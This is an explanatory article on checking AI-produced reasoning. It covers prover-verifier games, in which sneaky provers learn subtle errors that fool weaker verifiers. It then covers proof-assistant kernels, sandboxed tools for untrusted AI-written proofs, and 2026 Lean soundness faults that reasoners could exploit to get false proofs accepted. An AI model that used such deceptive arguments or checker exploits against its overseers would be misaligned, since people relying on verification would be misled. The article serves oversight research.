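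A second rule put more weight on correctness and worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart. The verifier could then do well in training by recognising the style, without learning anything about mathematics. Under the first rule, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

Training went well when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's power, training was unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetition. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out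 poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives an example in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. A calculator catches the first error but not the second, whose multiplications are correct but don't match the word problem. A proof assistant that received only those two multiplications would accept them too.

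Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them under three reward rules, for up to 8,000 steps. None of these provers succeeded after the initial round against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Verifiers with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of the three attacks until round 4.

These results show that the verifiers became harder to fool, but not that they are sound in Anil and colleagues' sense, which covers every possible prover. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly, requiring the verifier to reject all incorrect solutions from provers in the same model family as the helpful one. They add that there is no simple way to test even that. Because the verifier is itself a learned model, though smaller than the prover, a reader who relies on it has to trust that the next reasoner will not find a trick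 that the training provers missed.

This experiment also labels a solution correct based only on its final answer, so the verifier learns to score a solution highly even if a wrong sum happens to lead to the right answer. The training therefore does not directly train the verifier to check the written argument.

### The accuracy lost by writing checkable solutions

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, worked through each question in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. According to OpenAI, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones.

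In the main human test, 75 paid judges made 15,983 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. By the end of the game, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as the initial model's, and the prover solved considerably more problems. So training for a small verifier also helped people, which the researchers had not expected.

But the game achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the final accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for training on correctness alone. This loss is usually called the legibility tax. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overestimated it, because they used the same text as both the prover's working and its explanation to the verifier.

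The evidence that the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to judge is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over a month. They may have learned or grown tired during that time, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

Later reasoning models also vary in how much their writing helps a weaker model. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 openly available models. They showed two small models progressively longer portions of correct chains and recorded how often the small models reached the right answer. More accurate reasoners tended to be less helpful (correlation −0.39).

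The pattern has large exceptions. The most accurate reasoner, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th out of 12 for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third for accuracy and first for helpfulness, so a strong reasoner evidently can write reasoning that a weak model can use. Helping a model reach an answer is different from helping it spot a mistake, but Roytburg and colleagues found that their helpfulness measure partly predicted how well weak models could verify chains of thought in mathematics and logic. It was less predictive where the reasoning depended on facts.

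### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by letting one model solve the problem in any way, then training another to turn its working into a readable justification. Kim and Lee built a version of this called a decoupled prover-verifier game. They train a solver for correct answers, then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites its solutions, again in two roles. The faithful translator argues for the solver's answer, while the sneaky translator sees the true answer and argues for a different one. The verifier has to tell right answers from wrong ones.

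"Faithful" has another meaning here. A translation is faithful if it ends with the same answer as the solver's solution, even if the steps in between are entirely different. A faithful translation therefore doesn't show whether the solver's own reasoning was sound.

Kim and Lee prove that a verifier-first equilibrium is equivalent to three conditions holding together. The faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer, the verifier accepts its translation whenever that answer is right, and the verifier rejects any text that ends in a wrong answer. If the solver is wrong, the translation should therefore fail. The result depends on several assumptions:

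- the translator can write any text for any problem, and can change what it writes for one problem without affecting the others;
- some verifier within reach can separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly;
- every training problem has a known answer; and
- the players actually reach the equilibrium, with the verifier choosing its strategy in anticipation of the translator's best response.

Only the third is realistic for language models, and only in subjects such as school mathematics. Kirchner and colleagues prove a similar theorem but acknowledge that real models can produce only some of the possible strategies and that training may not find an equilibrium.

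Even if all the assumptions held, the theorem would not guarantee a readable argument. A verifier that could solve every problem itself would meet the conditions by comparing answers, and the translator could then write only the answer. The hope is that a weak verifier can't do this and has to rely on the argument, but the theorem doesn't require it to.

The experiment used versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, as the solver and translator, and a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems was as follows:

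| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This is unsurprising, because its prompt included that answer and an instruction to end with it. The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Kim and Lee used their own version of the game and note that its prover could not reason before writing its proof, which might explain some of the low score.

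Whether the translations are easier to check matters more, but Kim and Lee did not test this with people. Although they report that the translations became shorter and better structured, one of their examples is discouraging. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator gave yesterday's figure as 42, calculated today's as 126, and then wrote "168". Training had removed the addition, which was the step a reader most needed to see. The sneaky translator gave the same two figures and then wrote "126". Both show the same steps, so a verifier can tell which answer is right only by doing the missing addition itself.

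### What carries over from interactive proofs

Prover-verifier games take their definitions from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask the prover questions. Suppose a prover claims that two balls differ in colour, and the verifier is colour-blind. The verifier hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks the prover whether they were swapped. If the balls are the same colour, the prover can only guess, and if the test is repeated 20 times, the chance of guessing correctly every time is less than one in a million. The verifier can still make a mistake, but the chance of error has a known limit that applies to every prover, however clever.

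*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compares the theoretical power of different games. Anil and colleagues' single-message game corresponds to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, the factors of 8,051 prove that it is not prime. A game with several rounds of questions corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

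They also show that Anil and colleagues' theorem fails once the verifier is allowed a small chance of error, and allowing such error gives interactive proofs much of their power. In their own game, each player's loss depends on the verifier's performance on its worst problem rather than its average performance. They prove that the approximate verifier-first equilibria of this game are exactly the valid interactive proofs. A proof system is valid here if the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1, the total that guessing would give.

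Developers can't measure the worst case over all possible problems, so they train for average performance on examples. Hammond and Adam-Day did this when they trained GPT-4o to convince the smaller GPT-4o-mini that Python programs met their specifications. Letting the verifier ask questions improved its accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. A change to the training procedure then made the verifier trained alone much more accurate too, so some of the original gain was probably due to a weak baseline. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the strong theoretical guarantees do not extend to trained models, and that a prover trained to mislead a verifier might also learn to manipulate people.

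*Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the standard bound for repeated questioning, in which a false claim survives *T* rounds with probability at most *q*<sup>*T*</sup>, where *q* is its chance of surviving one. If *q* is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the bound to about 0.1%. But if a learned verifier can't recognise a certain flaw, *q* is 1 for that flaw, and more questions make no difference. The paper notes that the conditions for the guarantee do not automatically hold when the verifier is a language model.

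A second difficulty arises when the answer depends on human judgement or an outside database, because the classical results assume a computation with an exact mathematical definition. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends the results to such tasks under certain conditions. One is that the final answer must stay the same even if a small fraction of the responses from people or databases are wrong, so that the verifier can rely on spot checks. The invoice from the new supplier would not qualify, because a single clause in the firm's rules changes the answer and a spot check could easily miss it.

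Developers can also keep the game's trained prover but replace the learned verifier with a fixed, human-written program. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes one such method, Self-Proving Models. The verifier must be sound against every prover, while the model's success in convincing it is averaged over typical problems. If training goes badly, the model fails to prove some true answers, but false answers are no more likely to pass.

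## How a proof assistant confines trust to a small kernel

Proof assistants have relied on fixed checking programs since the 1970s. The software that searches for proofs is large and keeps changing, so it may contain bugs. Designers can make any bugs harmless either by letting only a few protected functions create theorems or by making the search program write out a complete proof for a separate program to check.

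### Theorems as a protected type

At Stanford University in 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner built a proof checker called LCF, named after the Logic for Computable Functions. It stored every proof in full. Gordon recalls in *From LCF to HOL* that this limited proofs to what the computer's memory could hold.

Milner moved to Edinburgh around 1973 and designed a successor that kept each theorem but discarded its proof. Something else then had to stop a faulty program from announcing a theorem that it had never proved. Milner's solution was to make theorems a protected type of data, which only the functions for the logic's own rules could create. In simplified code:

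```
protected type theorem = (assumptions, conclusion)

assume(A):
    return theorem([A], A)

combine(s, t):
    if s concludes "A implies B" and t concludes A:
        return theorem(assumptions of s and t, B)
    otherwise fail
```

Here `theorem([A], B)` means that B follows from A. Suppose a program calls `assume` on "if the total exceeds £10,000, the invoice needs two signatures", and again on "the total exceeds £10,000". Calling `combine` on the results gives a theorem that the invoice needs two signatures, with both assumptions still attached. A real kernel has more rules, but many are about as short as these.

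Anyone can now write a search program on top of the rules, including a dishonest one:

```
search(goal):
    for every pair s, t of known theorems:
        try r = combine(s, t)
        if r concludes goal: return r
    return theorem([], goal)      # an attempt to cheat
```

The last line would forge a theorem whenever the search failed, but the compiler rejects it because code outside the protected part can't create a `theorem` directly. Without that line, the program might miss an easy proof, run forever or return an unwanted theorem, but any theorem it returned would have been derived using the rules.

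Milner and two assistants designed a programming language, ML, whose strict type checking enforces this protection. Users could then add their own search methods without adding to the code that everyone had to trust. Isabelle, HOL and several other proof assistants descend from this design.

The protection guarantees that every theorem comes from the rules, but the rules themselves can be wrong. Gordon writes that the rules for making definitions in early versions of HOL seemed obviously correct until two people independently noticed that they allowed a definition to introduce a contradiction.

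### Complete proofs that another program can check

Lean keeps a proof object, which spells out every logical step of a proof. This approach goes back to Automath, a system that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began in the late 1960s. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, distinguishes the proof object from the script that a user writes. The script can call on large search programs that use any method, because the checker examines only the finished proof object. A proof assistant satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if a small independent program can check its proof objects. A sceptic could write their own checker and would then have to trust only that program and the logic.

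In Lean, each proposition is a type, and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The kernel works out the type of the proof object and compares it with the theorem, much as a compiler checks that a function expecting a number isn't given text.

Milner's design leaves a sceptic with nothing to recheck, so the sceptic has to trust the original kernel. In return, it saves memory. That was essential at Stanford, where the computer could address little more than a megabyte, and proofs have since grown along with computers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) is a mathematician's account of trying to compile Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines. The mathematician's own machine ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes.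 (Proof objects are not the only thing that takes up memory in such a project.)

Rechecking proofs can be fast. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and runs 20–50% slower than Lean's own kernel. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that a newer checker, con-leche, checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But de Moura, who created Lean, warns that the current way of passing proofs to other checkers can't handle the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

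Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, argues that proofs are not worth storing, and knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In July 2026, a false proof passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, nanoda. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, points out that this took a different bug in each program and an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Independent checkers make it harder to get a false proof accepted, but how much harder depends on how much their bugs differ from the kernel's.

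Paulson also objects to how much Lean's kernel contains. Isabelle constructs recursive functions and data types from a few basic axioms, using code outside the kernel, so a mistake in that code can't lead to a contradiction. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for such data types. In a discussion of how much code Lean users have to trust, van Doorn guessed about 20,000 lines for the kernel and 6,000 to 8,000 for each of two independent checkers (Dvořák and van Doorn, 2025, *Trusted codebase size*). Paulson's objection is a good argument for a simpler logic, but not necessarily against storing proofs. A system built on Milner's design can also store them if it has enough memory.

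Neither design checks the script, but Paulson recommends making it readable too, partly because a step that surprises the reader can reveal a wrong definition.

### The invoice in Lean

The correct argument about the £8,500 invoice, which comes to £10,200 with tax and so needs two signatures, could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem total : 8500 + 8500 * 20 / 100 = 10200 := rfl

theorem two_needed
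    (NeedsTwo : Nat → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ t, t > 10000 → NeedsTwo t) :
    NeedsTwo (8500 + 8500 * 20 / 100) := by
  rw [total]
  exact rule 10200 (by decide)
```

The claim comes before `:=` and the proof comes after it. In the first theorem, the proof `rfl` means that both sides evaluate to the same value. The kernel calculates the left side, gets 10,200 and accepts the proof.

In the second theorem, `NeedsTwo` is a property of whole numbers. The only information the kernel has about it is the assumption `rule`, which states that every total *t* above 10,000 has the property. Lean builds a proof object from the script in the last two lines. In that object, `rule 10200` is a function that takes a proof of 10,200 > 10,000 and returns a proof of `NeedsTwo 10200`. The search command `decide` supplies the proof of the inequality, and the kernel confirms that it proves exactly that inequality.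 The object then uses `total` to replace 10,200 with the original sum, and the kernel checks that the result matches the claim.

Argument (a) put the total at £9,850:

```
theorem wrong_total : 8500 + 8500 * 20 / 100 = 9850 := rfl
```

Lean rejects this, normally before the proof reaches the kernel. The kernel would reject it too, because the two sides come to 10,200 and 9,850. Replacing `rfl` with `by decide` gives a more useful error. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* shows that when `decide` finds that a claim is false, the error includes that fact.

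Argument (b) applied the limit to the price before tax:

```
theorem one_enough
    (OneEnough : Nat → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ price, price ≤ 10000 → OneEnough price) :
    OneEnough 8500 :=
  rule 8500 (by decide)
```

Lean accepts this because the theorem is only conditional: if one signature is enough whenever the pre-tax price is at most £10,000, then one is enough for this invoice.

The false sum would also pass if a translator listed it as an assumption instead of a step to prove. Because it contradicts arithmetic, every other statement would follow from it, including that the invoice needs no signatures. A reader has to check a theorem's assumptions as carefully as its conclusion.

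### What an acceptance in Lean rests on

When Lean accepts a theorem, a reader who relies on it is trusting several things:

- The logic must be free of contradictions. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro shows that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory stays consistent after the addition of infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sizes. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, prove a closer match. A statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers has a proof in Lean exactly if it has one in that extended set theory.
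- The axioms must be sound. Lean has three standard ones. They make logically equivalent propositions equal, allow a proof to choose an element from any non-empty type, and allow a proof to treat equivalent objects as equal after grouping them together.
- The kernel's code must apply the rules correctly.
- The compiler, the hardware and the supporting software, including the library for arithmetic on large numbers, must run that code correctly.
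- The formal statement must mean what the reader takes it to mean, which no kernel can establish.

Lean's developers have recently strengthened the two software items on this list. Lean now ships with four kernels besides the official one. Anthropic's Claude models wrote one of these, con-leche, under close supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. So if the set theory is consistent, con-leche can't accept a contradiction unless the software or hardware it runs on is faulty. The developers also have a version in another language, Rust, because a compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

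Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so the argument is partly circular. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if that proof depended on it. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that when an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, other Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

### Placeholders, added axioms and compiled code

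People who write long proofs often leave gaps to fill in later. In Lean, they mark a gap with `sorry`, which can stand in for a proof of any claim and which Lean treats as an axiom called `sorryAx`. The editor shows two blue check marks beside a theorem once Lean has accepted its proof, but the Lean Language Reference warns that they also appear when the proof uses an earlier theorem that has a gap. The command `#print axioms` finds such gaps by listing every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly or through other theorems.

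The same command finds axioms that someone has added. In argument (b), a translator could declare the false rule with the word `axiom` instead of making it a condition of the theorem. The theorem would then state unconditionally that one signature is enough, and a reader would find the rule only elsewhere in the file or in the list of axioms.

A third item to look for in the list is `native_decide`, now also written `decide +native`. With plain `decide`, the kernel redoes the calculation using the rules of the logic, which can be slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program and adopts the result as an axiom. The trusted base then includes Lean's compiler and any fast routine that a library has substituted for a slower definition. If a faulty multiplication routine gave 135,000 for 8,500 × 20, `native_decide` would put the tax at £1,350 and Lean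 would accept the false total of £9,850.

On Lean's public forum, Böving explained that compiled calculation suits people who have written a procedure themselves and want it to run at full speed, with no chance for outsiders to tamper with it (Böving and Morrison, 2025). Mathlib does not allow compiled calculation, and independent checkers can't confirm the results because they don't have Lean's compiler.

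Checking a proof's axioms is not enough if the proof comes from an untrusted source. A Lean file can run its own programs while Lean processes it. These programs could change the notation so that the theorem seems to make a different claim, or insert a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, and recommends a tool called comparator for both.

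The reader, or someone the reader trusts, writes a file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof. The untrusted party submits another file with the proof. Comparator builds the submission in a sandbox, where it can't interfere with the rest of the computer. It then checks that the theorem statements in the two files match, including every definition they use, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It can also require several kernels to accept the proof.

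This would stop a reasoner from slipping in the false rule from argument (b), as long as someone else had written the firm's rules into the reader's file. The reader would still have to trust the sandbox, comparator and that file. Comparator also fixes only the final claim, so it certifies the conclusion but does not check the written argument.

### Proof-carrying code

Operating systems face a similar problem when they run programs from strangers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that the operating system should publish a safety policy, and that the supplier should send each program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system checks the proof once, then runs the program at full speed without further checks.

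The operating system, not the supplier, decides what must be proved. It works backwards through the program from the last instruction, adding a condition wherever the program reads or writes memory. In one example, a program receives the address of a table entry containing a tag and a data word. It may read both, but it may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero.

If the program writes to the data word without first reading the tag, the supplier must prove that the data word is always writable. This doesn't follow from the policy, so the supplier has no proof to send. If the program first reads the tag and skips the write when the tag is zero, the supplier must prove only that the tag is readable and that the data word is writable when the tag is not zero, both of which follow from the policy.

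Necula and Lee tested this on packet filters, small programs that select network messages. Their prover took about 5 to 10 seconds to produce a proof when it needed no human help, and checking the proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

Proof-carrying code largely avoids the difficulty behind premise 2, because each machine instruction, unlike an English sentence, has an exact meaning that a few rules can capture. The guarantee is narrow, however. A filter that passes the check won't touch forbidden memory, but it may still select the wrong messages. The operating system's designers also have to get both the policy and the rules that turn a program into conditions right.

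### Checkers for untrusted solvers

Automated solvers search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions, or report that there isn't one. Philipp had AI agents build checkers for the certificates behind such reports. The simplest kind covers formulas made of true-or-false variables. Take four conditions on *x* and *y*:

1. *x* or *y*
2. *x* or not *y*
3. not *x* or *y*
4. not *x* or not *y*

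No choice of values satisfies all four conditions, and a certificate can show this in two lines. Line 5 states *x* and cites conditions 1 and 2. To verify it, the checker assumes that *x* is false. Condition 1 then makes *y* true, which breaks condition 2, so *x* must be true. Line 6 states a contradiction and cites line 5 and conditions 3 and 4. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, which breaks condition 4.

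For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote two checkers, one that they proved correct in Isabelle and one in Rust for speed. They verified the Rust checker with Verus, a tool that relies on the solver z3. To avoid trusting z3, they ran their own checkers on every answer it gave during that verification. All 3,726 z3 answers in the evaluation passed, but they came only from verifying the checkers and small example programs, so the success rate on other people's software could be lower.

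A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the agents' code or proofs. Philipp lists what users still have to trust:

| Trusted code | Lines |
|---|---|
| Specifications in Isabelle | 2,546 |
| Copies of the specifications for Verus | 2,538 |
| Programs that read input and run the Isabelle checkers | 5,649 |
| Unverified input reader for a Rust checker | 1,659 |
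| Input and output code for the Rust checkers | 1,150 |
| Tools that enforce the project's rules on the agents | 1,357 |

That comes to about 14,900 lines, compared with the roughly 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. But users must also trust the Isabelle kernel, the compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic, none of which the table includes. Philipp knows of three bugs in that part of Verus, though none affects these checkers. The specification for the simple formulas above takes only 26 lines of Isabelle, which a person can read closely, while the one for computer arithmetic takes 895.

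The code that reads the question is a weak point, because a checker that misreads the question may approve a valid proof about something else. One solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions and correctly proved that the withdrawn and current conditions conflicted. Philipp's checker for simple formulas accepted that proof, even though it didn't answer the question. The checkers for richer formulas therefore read the original question themselves. A review of the reader for computer arithmetic planted 18 errors in it, and the agents' original tests missed 15. Three of these could have led to false certificates, for example by confusing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents have since added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

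Philipp also had an agent attack the system with planted defects. The checkers rejected all five false certificates for simple formulas, but the attacks exposed six gaps in the tools and procedures around the checkers. In one attack, an altered output function printed "VERIFIED" for a proof that the checker had rejected. The altered program still passed verification because the proof of correctness did not cover the printed text.

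## Faults found in proof-checking kernels in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, premise 4, that the checker is sound, looked like the safest of the four. Breitner, one of Lean's developers, recalls that over many years people had found very few faults that could make Lean's kernel accept a false proof. Then language models became good at finding bugs. In July and August they helped people find a series of faults in the kernel, and people also found some in Lean's independent checkers and in other proof assistants.

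Patrick Hulin found an early fault in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program in a Lean file could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only while running in the same process as the kernel. According to release notes from Lean (2026), dated 22 July, such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The fault did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources, although the next one did.

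### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive searches have found no exception.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It had no gaps marked `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

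The disproof is not evidence for or against the Collatz conjecture. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the same trick could have "proved" that the conjecture is true, or the false claim that £8,500 plus 20% tax comes to £9,850.

De Moura explains the missing check in a postmortem of 1 August. Some data types contain themselves inside another type, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles such a definition by generating a simpler one. If the original had an unused parameter, the simpler one omitted it, and the kernel never checked that the value supplied for it had the right type. Lean's ordinary front end does check this, so only a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel could trigger the fault.

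Nanoda did check those values. Its own fault was that it extracted a component from a compound object without confirming the name of the object's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this fault, and nanoda's current version already had the fix. The disproof worked because the old version of nanoda wrongly accepted the expression that Lean's kernel skipped. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find such faults had just become available.

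Lean (2026) acknowledges in its release notes of 28 July that Comparator gave no protection either, because it still relies on a kernel to judge the proof. In slides for a talk that June, Lean (2026) had argued that disagreement between independent kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone, but in this case the two kernels agreed. A third checker, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these data types is a port of the official code.

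### The search for more faults

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI model specialised in cybersecurity. By 1 August the search had found more mistakes, which the developers corrected in six fixes. According to de Moura, nanoda caught all of them.

In the notes for version 4.33.0, Lean (2026) classes three of the six mistakes as soundness faults and a fourth as a possible one. There was no known way to produce a false theorem with the other two. Only one of the six could get a false proof past comparator, and only if the user had not also run an external checker such as nanoda.

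Selsam later reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with OpenAI's internal models. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. The notes for version 4.34.0 from Lean (2026) describe all three. The record below also includes the earlier faults.

| Fault | Reported by | Result with nanoda |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked values in some data types | Gopinathan, from Kumar's disproof | Did not have this fault, but a week-old copy had another that the disproof also used |
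| Six other mistakes in the kernel | Selsam | Caught all six |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions | Selsam | Caught both exploits |
| A test that answered "no" when it should have rejected its input | Selsam | Accepted the false proof |
| An overflowing counter in Lean's runtime | Selsam | Unaffected |

The equality fault shows how a kernel can go wrong even when each of its equality results is correct. The kernel's equality test never matches unequal expressions, but it sometimes fails to match equal ones. To save time, the kernel stored its results and combined them. If it had matched A with B and B with C, it also treated A and C as equal, even where the test itself would have failed to match them. Its result for A and C therefore depended on which expressions it had already compared. A carefully built input could exploit this inconsistency, and an OpenAI agent later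 produced two different exploits.

The next fault in the table is the one that nanoda shared. The kernel sometimes has to determine whether an expression is a proposition, because special restrictions apply to propositions. When it couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as a non-proposition and skipped the restrictions instead of rejecting the expression. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have this fault.

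The last fault was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory for compiled Lean programs, rather than in the kernel's logic. The runtime counts the references to each object. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push a counter past its maximum and corrupt the kernel's memory so that it accepted a contradiction. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

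A separate discovery shows how much of the trusted base lies outside the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports a bug in a Lean function that cuts pieces out of text. The bug made Lean show its blue check marks beside a short, meaningless "proof" of the theorem. Ilunga, of the security firm Trail of Bits, found it while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer and stresses that the kernel's logic was not at fault. Version 4.34.0 also stopped using old releases of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because their bugs could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

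### The dispute over rechecking

On 30 July, five days after Kumar's disproof appeared, Paulson used it to argue against storing proofs for a second checker, comparing the practice to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding when the first breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson also blamed the approach itself for the failure, since the fault lay in the built-in rules for data types that tend to come with logics that store proofs. Paulson acknowledged that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too, and recommended two simpler systems, HOL Light and HOL4, to anyone who cares most about soundness.

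De Moura drew nearly the opposite lesson in his postmortem two days later. Some users had suggested restricting the programs a Lean file can run, so that nobody could send a malformed definition straight to the kernel. De Moura called this misguided, because an attacker could write Lean's compiled files directly or alter its memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself, in its own process, and de Moura counts this separation among the main advantages of proof objects.

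Paulson's best evidence was that no independent checker was known to have caught a kernel's error. This soon went out of date, as Nanoda rejected Selsam's first finds and both exploits of the equality fault. Carneiro's attempt to prove lean4lean correct had also exposed a soundness bug, although the bug was found by writing the proof, not by running the checker. All these cases came from people looking for faults, and none was a mistake in a proof offered in good faith, so they are more informative about hostile reasoners than about ordinary mathematicians.

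The later findings mostly support Paulson on the size of the kernel. At least two of the first six faults Selsam found concerned the same built-in data types. Lean's developers have since started to simplify the logic, and in August Breitner released a tool, lean-inductive-models, that builds any Lean data type out of five basic ones and proves that the expected rules hold. This is close to the laborious construction that Paulson recommends. The tool also caught both exploits of the equality fault.

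But a simpler logic would not have prevented the counter from overflowing. A system built on Milner's design also depends on a compiler and on memory management. Lean's users could at least recheck the stored proof with a checker that ran on different software.

### How much protection a second checker gives

Suppose, for illustration, that a determined reasoner has a 10% chance of finding a usable fault in the official kernel, has the same chance with a second checker, and can exploit both faults in a single proof, as Kumar's disproof did. If the faults are independent, the chance of fooling both checkers is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

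However, some faults are shared, and Nanoda had one of the ten in the table. If a tenth of the official kernel's faults are also in the second checker, the chance becomes 10% × (10% + 90% × 10%), or 1.9%. Among the seven faults that definitely threatened soundness, the share is one in seven, which gives a chance of about 2.3%. These figures are only a rough guide, because ten faults are a small sample and nearly all came from one person's search of the official kernel.

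If half the faults were shared, the chance would rise to 5.5%. Lean4lean may be closer to that level of sharing than nanoda is, because it copied the official treatment of data types and runs on Lean's own runtime. But it probably lacked the one fault that nanoda shared, so running both gives more protection than running either alone.

An old copy of the second checker adds almost no protection. Once a fix is public, anyone can read about the fault, and the chance of finding it in an unpatched checker approaches 100%, so the reasoner's overall chance returns to the original 10%. After the Collatz case, Lean's developers made the online version of comparator run nanoda by default and began to track nanoda's updates daily.

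### A kernel with a proof of its own

In October, de Moura announced `lake check`, a command that exports a project's proofs and has the official kernel recheck them in a sandbox, without the rest of Lean. Adding `--paranoid` also rechecks them with nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron (con-leche's Rust version), and a copy of the official kernel that stops when its memory is corrupted. The ordinary kernel might silently give a wrong answer in that case.

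Con-leche grew out of an experiment that Breitner began on 30 July. Breitner asked Claude to modify nanoda to justify each of its steps in a small, separate system for set theory. Each run would then come with its own justification, so a reader would not have to trust the checker in general. This worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow to be practical. Con-leche instead has a single proof, made in advance, that covers every run. Breitner supervised Claude's work on both the program and the proof.

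The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude, but a person still has to read the theorem statement and judge whether it is the right guarantee.

Con-leche is a Lean program, so a proof about its algorithm can't protect it from faults in the Lean runtime, such as the overflowing counter. Breitner therefore used AI to produce con-ron, then proved that it follows con-leche's algorithm using Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean. Nine of the ten faults in the table were programming mistakes in the kernel, the kind that con-leche's proof excludes.

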